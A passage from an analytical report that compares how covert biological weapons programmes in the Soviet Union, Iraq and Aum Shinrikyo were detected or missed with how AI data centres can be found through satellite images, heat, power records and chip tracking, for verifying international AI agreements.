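Analysts had therefore recognised two of the five real sites in the table, and they were wrong about three of the five sites they suspected. Al Daura had good laboratory safety equipment but no heavy guard, so it matched only half of the expected pattern. Why analysts missed Al Hakam is harder to explain, since it stood alone in the desert behind substantial security and its layout resembled Al Muthanna's.

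After the war, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check everything except the nuclear programme, which it left to the IAEA. Economic sanctions would remain until Iraq complied. Iraq secretly destroyed its biological weapons in 1991, before inspectors could find them, but kept the equipment. It presented Al Hakam as a factory for animal feed and pesticide, and threatened scientists with execution if they revealed how far the weapons work had gone.

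UNSCOM could do things that no intelligence agency could. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* of April 1995 describes a system of inspections, equipment inventories, aerial photographs and information from foreign suppliers, and states that no single element would be enough. Inspectors also met with American photo analysts and described what the buildings that looked suspicious from the air were like on the ground. Smithson credits these meetings with improving the analysts' interpretations.

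Al Hakam's isolation and security did not fit its cover story as a feed and pesticide factory. Iraqi farmers also disliked the pesticide because they had to sprinkle it on each plant by hand.

The inspectors found a more damaging inconsistency in Iraq's imports. Bacteria need nutrients, called growth media, which hospitals buy to identify infections. In autumn 1994, according to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war, UNSCOM tried to draw up a "material balance" of Iraq's growth media and equipment. The principle is the same as in ordinary bookkeeping:

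unexplained amount = imports − documented use − remaining stock

Smithson reports that Iraq imported about 39 tons of growth media, supposedly for its health ministry. In February 1995, Wright wrote in the *Los Angeles Times* that the purchases far exceeded any peaceful medical need. When inspectors confronted them, Iraqi officials claimed to have distributed the material across the country. When the inspectors asked for the material or the paperwork, the officials said both had been lost in the uprisings after the war. Down To Earth's *Unveiling the horrors* (1995) reports that 17 tonnes were at issue by July.

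The quantity of growth media was much better evidence than the aluminium tubes of 2002, because hospitals could not plausibly have used so much. Inspectors could also check Iraq's explanation that the media had gone to hospitals, since hospitals that had received it should have had some record of it.

Iraq confessed in stages, which the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) of October sets out:

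- On 1 July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme and produced biological agents, but denied putting them into weapons.
- On 7 August, General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan.
- On 17 August, Iraq admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads. Smithson gives 157 bombs.
- On 20 August, inspectors took possession of a large collection of documents.

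Inspectors had forced Iraq's main admission five weeks before Kamel left. His departure then led Iraq to disclose the weapons and much of the detail. The documents also led Iraq to admit that its programme for VX, a nerve agent, was larger than it had declared that spring, so even the more expensive chemical work had remained partly hidden after four years of inspections.

Sanctions put pressure on Iraq to stop denying the programme. In May 1995 its deputy prime minister offered to discuss biological weapons in return for progress towards lifting the sanctions. An importer under no such pressure could have refused to answer questions about its purchases.

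UNSCOM's success also came too late to serve as a warning, because Iraq had filled its weapons more than four years before the first admission. In 1999 the inspectors reported that they still could not produce a reliable material balance for the biological programme, because neither side of the balance had a firm basis (United Nations, 1999).

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, left more obvious traces than either government. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, recruited science graduates and doctors, including a chemist from the University of Tsukuba and a biologist who had studied at Kyoto University. Its front companies bought large quantities of chemicals, and the group acquired a Russian helicopter and a remote sheep farm in Australia. When Asahara and his followers flew to Australia in September 1993, customs officers found chemicals in mislabelled containers, and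 a court fined two members.

The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread biological agents several times between 1990 and 1995, without any known deaths. In the summer of 1993, people living near its building in Kameido, a district of Tokyo, complained of a terrible smell. The group refused to let officials in to investigate. The officials took a sample of liquid from outside the building and found no evident danger, and nobody recognised the smell as an attack at the time. Years later, after members had confessed to trying to spread anthrax, a laboratory found anthrax bacteria in the stored sample and matched them to a harmless strain used in animal vaccines.

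Aum Shinrikyo's chemical work was more dangerous than its biological work. On 27 June 1994, members released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto, killing seven people immediately and fatally injuring another. Police concentrated on a local man who had reported the attack and whose wife was among the injured. The following month, people near the group's compound at Kamikuishiki, a village by Mount Fuji, complained of fumes. Police took soil from the area and by November had found a residue that sarin leaves. The newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported the finding on 1 January 1995, and the group then hurried to destroy evidence.

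Police were preparing to raid the buildings of the religious group Aum Shinrikyo when its members released sarin on the Tokyo underground on 20 March 1995, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands. The raids began two days later.

Several things had held the police back. Aum Shinrikyo had been a legally registered religious organisation since 1989, and officials were wary of interfering with religion because of Japan's history of persecution before 1945. The group answered criticism with lawsuits. Each prefecture had its own police force, so the officers investigating Matsumoto were not responsible for Kamikuishiki, and nobody had put the complaints, purchases and crimes together early enough. Making sarin was not a specific crime until Japan passed a law against it in April 1995. Foreign agencies offered no help either, and a US Senate investigation later found that American intelligence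 had paid the group almost no attention.

Aum Shinrikyo's work was easiest to detect from nearby, because neighbours could smell fumes that a satellite would not have seen. By November 1994 the police had chemical evidence that was very hard to explain innocently, about four months before the underground attack. Earlier signs were more ambiguous, since many companies buy chemicals and many factories smell. An official in 1993 also had no reason to expect a religious group to be cultivating anthrax.

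### The false alarm over mobile laboratories

Governments that had underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before 1991 overestimated them in 2002. The National Intelligence Estimate that cited the aluminium tubes also stated with "high confidence" that Iraq's biological programme was active and larger than before the Gulf War. It described seven mobile production units, one on rails and six on lorries. US secretary of state Colin Powell cited the alleged mobile units at the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003 as part of the case for war.

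The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons plants came from one Iraqi defector, whom intelligence agencies called Curveball. He told his story to German intelligence, and American analysts relied on reports of what he said without questioning him themselves. After the invasion, American troops found two trailers, which the CIA at first described as mobile weapons plants. Investigators later concluded they were for filling weather balloons with hydrogen. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he made the story up.

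According to Smithson, the Iraq Survey Group found no credible evidence of mobile weapons laboratories or an active programme. Iraq Survey Group (2004) reported that Iraq had researched its own growth media in the 1990s, and suspected that Iraq hoped to resume the programme one day. But it had no direct evidence that Iraq had used these media to make anthrax.

The error shows how weak evidence can seem adequate when a technology is hard to detect. A mobile laboratory would not appear as a fixed site on satellite images, so analysts could explain away the lack of pictures. Iraq had also hidden a real programme before, which made another one more likely. Neither fact made the source, Curveball, more reliable. Several reports that repeat one man's account should count as a single piece of evidence.

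Britain made a similar mistake when a government dossier claimed that Iraq could deploy some chemical and biological weapons within 45 minutes. This claim also came from a single uncorroborated source.

### What makes a programme visible

Smithson asks whether knowing how governments organise such work could make it easier to find. She compares the Soviet and Iraqi programmes using declassified intelligence, inspection reports and histories. She also draws on her visits to 16 former Soviet weapons facilities and her interviews with more than 100 Soviet scientists, a few Iraqi scientists and dozens of UNSCOM inspectors.

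Moodie and colleagues had proposed a list of eight indicators in 2008. Smithson's headings are broader, but the two sets overlap:

| Subject | Smithson | Moodie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Intentions | Motives and military doctrine | Known chemical or nuclear weapons programmes |
| Capability | Level of science, technology and safety | High-containment laboratories; civilian biotechnology; unusual biological compounds |
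| People | Social conditions in which scientists work | Mismatch between trained scientists and jobs; publications per scientist; scientists' contacts |
| Organisation and openness | Chain of command and political control | Openness of business |
| Outside evidence | What images, informants and inspections revealed | No separate indicator |

An analyst could collect most of the information for the 2008 list without entering a suspect site. Using Smithson's headings requires much more inside knowledge, and her account depends heavily on people who spoke after the programmes had ended. Her headings are therefore more useful for interpreting a suspicious site than for finding one.

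She concludes that Western agencies missed or dismissed valid signs of secret programmes in the Soviet Union and Iraq. Defectors, foreign visits and later disarmament work confirmed the Soviet programme, and UNSCOM's inspections confirmed the Iraqi one. She recommends that agencies consult former inspectors, pharmaceutical engineers and people who install laboratory equipment, and that governments add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention.

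Her evidence supports the advice about experts, since debriefers without the right background rejected Alibek's true statements. But the study covers only two countries, both with programmes, so it cannot measure how often the same features occur in countries without programmes. Authoritarian government alone is a poor test, although she observes that all the states under suspicion today have it. Many authoritarian states have no known programme, and Britain, France, Canada and the United States once had programmes.

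The 2008 list has a similar problem. Its authors intended it to direct attention, and say that it cannot supply a "smoking gun". Applied to Iraq, it would have given a mixed result:

- Iraq had openly used chemical weapons against Iran, which was a good reason to suspect it of biological work too.
- Counting high-containment laboratories would have helped little, because Iraq made biological agents in buildings that lacked such containment.
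- In March 1990 the Defense Intelligence Agency noticed that a research centre at Tuwaitha was buying supplies for genetic engineering but publishing nothing about it, and suspected weapons work. Smithson reports that investigators later found no evidence that Iraq had used genetic engineering to improve its weapons.

The Soviet case is just as problematic for the indicator that compares trained scientists with available jobs. Moodie and colleagues cite Biopreparat's enormous workforce as an example of a mismatch, but an analyst in 1980 would not have known its size, which outsiders later learned largely from defectors.

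Some of the indicators also contradict each other. Suspicious publications are listed as a warning, but so is a lack of publications. Scientists may attract attention by attending certain conferences or by staying away. Each interpretation can make sense in a particular case, but if both a sign and its absence count as evidence of guilt, analysts can find support for almost any suspicion. To avoid this, they would need to decide beforehand which pattern they expect.

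### Why inspectors succeeded where satellites failed

Koblentz argues in *Living Weapons*, a book on biological warfare and international security, that offensive programmes lack easily detectable signatures, that offensive, defensive and civilian work overlap, and that governments work hard to deceive outsiders. As a result, intelligence agencies have both underestimated and overestimated their adversaries. He notes that every American allegation about Iraq's biological weapons activities before the 2003 invasion was wrong, but considers the earlier intelligence on Iraq and the Soviet Union better than commonly believed.

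UNSCOM's success is consistent with his argument, which mainly concerns agencies trying to find a programme from outside. The inspectors could enter buildings, question staff and demand records. They also knew which country to investigate, so they had far less to search than an agency watching laboratories worldwide. A surplus of growth media would have been hard to notice if nobody had asked suppliers what they had sold to Iraq.

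But the deception Koblentz describes can also help inspectors. A government that hides a weapons plant behind a civilian one has to invent customers, output and uses for its equipment, and inspectors can check each of these claims. The Soviet Union avoided much of this problem because Biopreparat made genuine products, whereas Iraq had to make up hospital deliveries.

Purkitt (2005), in *Biowarfare Lessons, Emerging Biosecurity Issues, and Ways to Monitor Dual-Use Biotechnology Trends*, compares Iraq with South Africa, which had a secret chemical and biological programme under apartheid. From this comparison, she also expects early research to be hard to detect but full-scale production to remain hard to hide. No single control stopped either programme. In Iraq, import controls, sanctions, intelligence and continuous inspections together slowed the work and made it much more expensive.

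The Soviet Union is a serious counterexample to the claim that large-scale production is hard to hide. It hid factories with fermenters several storeys high, and Smithson writes that the outside of the Stepnogorsk buildings, apart from some recognisable bunkers, did not reveal what they contained. Large-scale production is hard to hide from someone who can enter the site, but it is not necessarily easy to see from space. Moodie and colleagues also expect future programmes to need fewer large plants and stockpiles, because a state could rely on civilian industry and produce weapons only when it wanted them.

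### Expertise as the main barrier

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the greatest obstacle to making biological weapons is tacit knowledge, meaning practical skill that people learn by working together and cannot fully write down. She draws on interviews with former weapons scientists in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan, and disputes the common belief that the weapons are easy to make once someone has the materials. Living organisms behave unpredictably, so a team with the right equipment and publications may still fail for years.

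The results of past programmes fit her argument reasonably well:

| Programme | Duration and cost, as she gives them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years, $35 billion | Several working weapons; mostly exploratory work on engineered organisms |
| United States | 27 years, $700 million | A small arsenal |
| Iraq | 20 years, over $80 million in the last five | Ineffective bombs |
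| South Africa | 12 years, over $30 million | Poisons for assassination |
| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years, about $10 million | Failure at every stage of its biological work |

Secrecy makes these difficulties worse. Scientists learn from one another, but a covert project keeps them apart so that none can reveal too much. The Soviet rule against talking to colleagues in neighbouring laboratories protected the programme from informants but probably also slowed its research. Concealment therefore slows a project, which gives outsiders longer to discover it. Hymans found a similar pattern in badly managed nuclear programmes.

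Purchases can reveal that a project exists, as Iraq's purchases of growth media did, but by her argument they are a poor guide to how close it is to a working weapon. An agency that measures progress by counting equipment will tend to overestimate the threat. Screening orders for synthetic DNA has the same limitation, because it shows what someone wants to obtain but little about whether they could use it.

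To judge a programme's progress, analysts would have to watch people and organisations. They could ask whether a team has stayed together for years, whether any of its members have done such work before and whether experienced foreigners are helping it. According to Purkitt, Iraq sent some of its early recruits abroad for advanced study, but by the mid-1980s it was choosing staff more for loyalty than for skill. The study abroad would have suggested a growing programme and the emphasis on loyalty a weaker one, but neither would have appeared in a list of imports.

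These signs are also ambiguous, because thousands of students study biology abroad for ordinary reasons and most long-lived teams of microbiologists are doing medical research. A former weapons scientist joining a foreign institute is much rarer and so a better clue. Smithson describes a 1995 case in which Iraq negotiated with a former deputy director of Biopreparat to buy two large fermentation lines, supposedly to make animal feed protein. The seller knew nothing about making that product, and Russia refused to license the export.

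Past failures do not prove that expertise will remain as great a barrier. Unsuccessful programmes may have failed as much because of corruption, war or poor leadership as because of a lack of skill, and Aum Shinrikyo still killed people with a chemical weapon after its biological work had failed. Moodie and colleagues accept that tacit knowledge matters in the short term, but expect it to become less of an obstacle as technology advances and more biologists are trained. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that new machines still need skilled users who can adapt them and correct their errors. But her interviews ended in 2012, so they cannot show how much of that skill today's technology could replace.

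## Finding AI data centres by their buildings, heat and power

A large AI data centre needs power and cooling equipment that few other buildings have. This makes it easier to recognise from outside than a biological weapons laboratory, which can look like a dairy or a vaccine factory. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much electricity as a small city. The chips turn that electricity into heat, which the operator has to release outdoors.

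*Verification methods for international AI agreements* sets two standards for detecting violations. Detection should be early enough that a state has not yet gained any meaningful unauthorised advantage, and reliable enough that a violation would very probably be found. Data centres can be detected early enough if someone notices them during construction, but whether they can be detected reliably depends mostly on their size.

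### From a news report to a chip count

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, keeps a public database of large AI data centres called the Frontier Data Centers Hub. Its *Methodology* explains how staff find a site, study it and calculate its capacity.

The search usually starts with a published source, such as a company announcement, a news report, a social media post or another database. *The New York Times*, for example, first alerted the researchers to Amazon data centres in Mississippi. They knew only that some of these were in Madison County, so they searched satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings there from their resemblance to an Amazon data centre already identified in Indiana. Other discoveries are accidental. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio, the researchers came across Amazon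 and Microsoft sites nearby.

In satellite images, three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory:

- **Cooling equipment:** rectangular units with fans on top, either around the building or on its roof.
- **Backup generators:** a row of rectangular units beside the building, usually powered by diesel.
- **A substation:** the equipment that connects the site to the electricity grid.

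The researchers then work out when each part of the site was built. Free images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite, are frequent enough to show when builders clear the land and put up the walls, but too coarse to show individual machines. Counting fans requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

Local permits add details that images cannot provide. Data centres normally need an air quality permit for their backup diesel generators, which gives the number and capacity of the generators. Operators often install enough backup power for the whole site, so this capacity can indicate the site's power demand. At the largest AI data centres, however, backup capacity is increasingly far below peak demand, so an estimate based only on the permit can be too low.

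Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at the institute, explains in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that cooling equipment is useful because it indicates how much power a site uses. Power in turn indicates how much compute the site has and what it cost. To estimate the capacity of each cooling unit, the researchers use a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Its inputs include the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space that the unit takes up. Two formulas turn the result into power:

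IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total power = IT power × peak power usage effectiveness

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment uses. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lights and power supplies, which the cooling system also removes. Peak power usage effectiveness is the ratio of the site's total power capacity to its IT power capacity. When it lacks better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a ratio of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others.

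One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these measurements the model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons a minute equals one "cooling tower ton", or 4,396 watts, so the permit implies almost the same figure:

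144,480 / 3 × 4,396 watts = about 212 megawatts

The next step is to estimate the number of chips:

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × overheads)

The overheads cover the rest of each server and the other computing equipment. For servers not made by Nvidia, the researchers use a combined factor of 1.74. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power and chips that each draw 1 kilowatt would therefore hold about 57,000 chips. Multiplying that number by each chip's speed relative to an H100 gives the site's H100-equivalents.

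Images do not show which chips a data centre contains. Unless a company has disclosed this, the researchers infer it from chip ownership records, assuming that chips go into use one quarter after they are sold. For example, they assume that a Microsoft data centre operating by the second quarter of 2025 contains Nvidia B200s. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the database entry for the Nebraska site, lists four types of Google's own chips. The chip count depends partly on sales data, even when the power estimate comes entirely from images.

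### Errors and coverage

A site's real cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment, but Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Its estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it learned the true capacity. Where it had some other figure for comparison, the model's predictions were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. Further analysis suggests that 80 per cent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

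The model would probably be less accurate on unfamiliar sites than these comparisons suggest, because the researchers adjusted it to fit the reference figures. Misidentifying the equipment is a larger danger. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the model's estimate was 1.5 gigawatts (1,500 megawatts), which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The model does not cover Amazon's standard data centre because it has no obvious fans outside, although one building can hold tens of thousands of chips.

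Having several sources for one site helps to catch such mistakes. For OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, the researchers had six estimates of each building's power capacity, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

Epoch AI's database has grown quickly. In November 2025 it covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put at about 15 per cent of the AI compute delivered to customers worldwide. By 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated the database's coverage at 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. It now contains 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. With cooling and other equipment, the total is 19.6 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts.

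The researchers have found 46 per cent of the world's compute, but this is not a detection rate, because they mostly choose large sites that opened in 2024 or later. Most of the sites they have covered are in the United States, where local governments often publish permits. Much of the missing compute is probably in data centres that nobody is hiding, including many below 100 megawatts. The 46 per cent figure is also weak evidence that the same method would find a secret site, because owners publicised much of the compute it includes.

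The method can give early notice of a large site. Data centres in the database in November 2025 took, or were projected to take, between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 gigawatt of total power. The shortest time was the 12 months that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, planned for its Colossus 2 data centre.

Forecasts of when a site will be ready are less certain. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected five sites to pass 1 gigawatt of total power in the first seven months of 2026. Its later figures put two of them, New Carlisle in Indiana and Colossus 2, above that level once cooling is included, and Abilene at about that level. But Meta's Prometheus, which Epoch had expected to pass 1 gigawatt in May, is not among the five largest sites, the smallest of which has only 473 megawatts of IT power.

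### When announcements and images disagree

Images are most useful for checking claims about a site whose location is already known. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* does this for data centres in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and Memphis, Tennessee. Its author had worked on the Frontier Data Centers Hub, so the study is not an entirely independent check on the hub's methods.

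Khazna, a large data centre company in the Middle East, announced the Ajman project on 15 October 2024. It planned 20 halls of 5 megawatts each and said that construction had begun. An image from the previous day showed disturbed ground inside the outline of the site, which is consistent with that claim. On 21 April 2025 the company said that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and in August the metal frame still seemed to be nearing completion. According to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

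Khazna also changed the schedule. It first said that the data centre would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, then gave December 2026 for the end of an "initial project phase". According to the study, the later date is much more realistic, since most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. A rival government relying on the first announcement would have expected the compute more than a year too early.

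The earliest Ajman image in the study dates from May 2024, five months before the company announced the construction. It shows two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units, which could have belonged to almost any building project.

In Memphis, xAI installed gas turbines to power its first Colossus data centre. The local authorities had offered permits for 15 temporary turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. The study calls this a clear violation. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October showed 12 turbines.

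Overhead photography worked in this case, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. The permits were public, someone had paid for a flight specifically to photograph the turbines, and nobody had to search for the data centre because everyone already knew where it was.

The Memphis images also allowed a rough estimate of power. The local utility had said that one new substation would supply 150 megawatts. The images showed another of about the same size, which would probably supply a similar amount. This matched the utility's plan for a further 150 megawatts. Estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with an expected capacity of 300. Such estimates are accurate enough to recognise an enormous data centre but not to check a precise limit on its compute.

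The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. Even the sites it concentrates on, those of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, may look too much like other large buildings. Equipment also varies between countries. Substations in the Emirates may be indoors because of the heat, and Epoch AI notes that Chinese ones are often inside a rectangular building.

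Cost is another obstacle to a wide search. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, covering 10 million square kilometres once, roughly the area of China, would cost about $150 million. Searchers could spend less by first looking for new construction in free, low-resolution images, but they would then have to examine a great many warehouses, factories and housing estates.

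### What thermal images add

An ordinary photograph can show that a data centre is finished, but not whether it is running. Heat is a better sign of that. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for buildings whose temperature stays within a narrow range all day, because the chips run constantly and the cooling system keeps removing their heat.

SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal images from space, published a thermal image of a large data centre in Rockdale, Texas, at a resolution of 3.5 metres. SatVu reported that heat from the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards showed which parts of the site were active. Repeated images could show when each new section starts up. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal pictures from drones for the same purpose.

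Most of the satellite evidence so far comes from SatVu, which sells the images. SatVu did not compare its reading of the Rockdale image with the operator's records, and the Federation of American Scientists still lists thermal satellite images of data centres as a subject for future research. More images may become available, since SatVu launched a second thermal satellite in March 2026.

The Rockdale site belongs to a bitcoin mining company. Its chillers and transformers give off heat because its computers are working, just as they would at an AI data centre. A thermal image can therefore show whether a building's computers are running, but not whether they are being used for AI or for mining cryptocurrency.

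### Power lines and electricity records

Large data centres need large electricity connections, which are often visible from space. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* compares their demand for power with that of aluminium smelters and desalination plants, whose transmission lines are visible even in public satellite images. The paper considers it unlikely that any large data centre currently gets its power through buried transmission lines.

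Power lines are weak evidence of a data centre because aluminium smelters need them too. The same proposal raises the possibility of sending inspectors to every smelter to check that none has secretly become a data centre. This might be practical for smelters, but the number of inspections would grow quickly if the search included smaller power users.

Electricity records provide more detail, because they show how demand changes over the day. Most commercial buildings use much more power at some hours than at others, while a data centre's demand is high and nearly constant. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how well this pattern identifies a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10 megawatts. A utility could easily see such a customer in its records, but many other customers look similar, including smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, chip factories and large hospital or university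 campuses.

Cryptocurrency mines are especially hard to tell apart from AI data centres. The US Energy Information Administration identified 137 mines in the United States, with a combined estimated capacity of 10,275 megawatts. They average 75 megawatts each, several times the demand of the hypothetical AI site, and some mines reach 500 megawatts.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe satellite images and electricity records as independent, because a data centre that looks like an ordinary building may still have an unusual electricity demand. Using both should therefore miss fewer sites, but it would not rule out cryptocurrency mines, which can trigger both tests.

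In a dispute between governments, a state could share electricity records with international inspectors more readily than other intelligence, because the records are generally less sensitive. But someone must first get them from the utility, which is difficult if the suspected government controls it.

### How detection weakens with size

The best available evidence on the smallest data centres that satellites can detect comes from Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), software that identifies data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 megawatts in its test. It missed all four sites below 10 megawatts in the available sample, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the four was a small university cluster.

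This is a single open analysis, and four small sites are too few to establish the exact size below which detection fails. The test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the limit could lie anywhere in that range, or above it if the larger sites were unusually easy to recognise.

The perfect result for large sites is also hard to interpret because Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many there were. If there were only 20, software that misses one large site in seven would still have about a 5 per cent chance of finding them all. They also do not report how many other buildings the software wrongly flagged, so readers cannot calculate how likely a flagged building is to be a data centre. They accept that the test does not establish the smallest data centre that can be detected, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

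A separate argument for the 10-megawatt limit is based on cooling. Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt site can fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have a cooling tower. In the United States, 3 per cent of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones.

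A cooling tower on a small building is therefore a useful clue, but not conclusive. At a rate of 3 per cent, a million smaller commercial buildings would include 30,000 with cooling towers. Data centres of this size usually have rows of tall towers on the ground, which are rarer than the compact rooftop units on some other buildings. An analyst who looked for such rows would have fewer false matches to check.

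Designers of data centres with 1,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 1 megawatt, tend to use air-cooled chillers. These long boxes also stand on or beside hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre container, and its cooling units resemble the packaged air conditioners on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings. It draws about 100 kilowatts, and millions of ordinary businesses each draw a similar amount.

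Koopmanschap and Barten rate three methods at each size, assuming that nobody is trying to hide the site:

| Method | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Images from aircraft or drones | Works | Works | Works partly | Fails |
| Electricity records | Works | Works partly | Works partly | Fails |

Deliberate concealment weakens all these methods.

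The ratings are the researchers' judgements, and the researchers did not test each method at each size. The ratings are still plausible, because smaller data centres are physically more like ordinary buildings. The methods also need different kinds of access. Any country with satellites can photograph a site from space, but aircraft need permission to enter the airspace, and getting electricity records requires the utility's help. In a hostile country, outsiders may therefore have only satellite images, which are the first method to fail as sites get smaller.

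Sites below the limit also cost much less. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of a data centre at about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. If small sites cost the same per watt, a 10-megawatt site would cost $380 million and a 1-megawatt site $38 million. Many companies and almost any government could afford a site that satellites would probably miss. Whether such a site could produce a dangerous model depends on how much compute the training needs.

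### Converting chips to megawatts

The limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents is less precise than it looks, because sources convert compute to power differently:

| Estimate or site | Power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 130 | 100,000 | 770 |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
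| New Carlisle, Epoch AI | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Colossus 2, Epoch AI | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Abilene, Epoch AI | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Omaha in September 2026, Epoch AI | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| Omaha as projected for late 2028, Epoch AI | 395 | 904,000 | 2,290 |

The first two rows differ even though both papers cite an Nvidia data sheet for the same H100 server. Rounding probably explains part of the difference. The figures for named sites count IT power and leave out most of the cooling. They vary mainly because the sites contain different chips. Amazon's New Carlisle site uses more power than Colossus 2 but has about a quarter less compute.

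If the 130-megawatt figure for 100,000 H100s covers only the servers, adding Epoch AI's standard allowances for other computing equipment and for cooling would raise the total to about 180 to 210 megawatts. A site with 10,000 H100s would then need 18 to 21 megawatts, about twice the figure that Koopmanschap and Barten use. Such a site should be easier to detect than they suggest.

Newer chips, by contrast, make a given amount of compute harder to detect because they need less power. At the efficiency projected for Omaha in 2028, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need only 4.4 megawatts of IT power, which is below the size at which the classifier is known to work. A 10-megawatt site could hold about 23,000. Buildings, fans and power lines indicate a site's power, so an agreement that limits compute would have to keep updating the conversion from megawatts to compute.

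### Finding the building without knowing its use

Photographs and even accurate estimates of a site's power and chips don't show who is using the chips or for what purpose. The entry for Google's data centre in Omaha estimates the IT power at 237 megawatts and lists Google as the owner of the chips, but it gives the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing capacity from Oracle, Amazon and others, and the arrangement for a particular site is often secret.

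Observers also cannot tell from a data centre's buildings, heat and power what its chips are doing. The sites in the Epoch AI database may train new models, run existing ones for customers or carry out experiments. During a training run, the chips constantly exchange data in a pattern that an observer might recognise, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this traffic stays on the site's internal network. The traffic that leaves the building is modest and irregular, so it is at best a weak clue to what the chips are doing.

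*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expresses doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. According to the Federation of American Scientists, images taken during construction can sometimes reveal something about the interior, because the foundations may show how many rows of equipment the owner plans to install. The roof hides the foundations once it is built.

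Visitors to Yongbyon in North Korea were able to identify centrifuges that could not be seen in satellite images. A visit to a data centre would reveal less, because AI chips look the same whether they are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need access to computing records as well as the building.

One proposed check compares the electricity a site uses with the amount its declared chips should need. Much higher use could indicate undeclared chips. The comparison is difficult when a building mixes old and new chips, or AI chips and other computers, because their efficiency differs.

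Inspectors can also check the training itself. The operator keeps a detailed record of each training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model saved along the way. Inspectors choose a few short segments, repeat them in a data centre that both sides trust, and see whether the results match. This takes far less computing than repeating the whole run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that designing and introducing such a system would take one to five years. The estimate is low-confidence and assumes political support comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

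Both checks require the owner to admit inspectors or hand over records, so they apply only to data centres that outsiders already know about. For undeclared sites, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends combining satellite, aerial and infrared images with inspections of suspicious locations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking the chips instead, on the grounds that hidden data centres are difficult to find.

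## Purchase records for centrifuge parts, DNA and AI chips

A hidden data centre would be easier to find if someone had tracked its chips from the factory. The same is true of projects that depend on other scarce inputs. A project that cannot make what it needs has to buy it, often before there is a building for a satellite to photograph.

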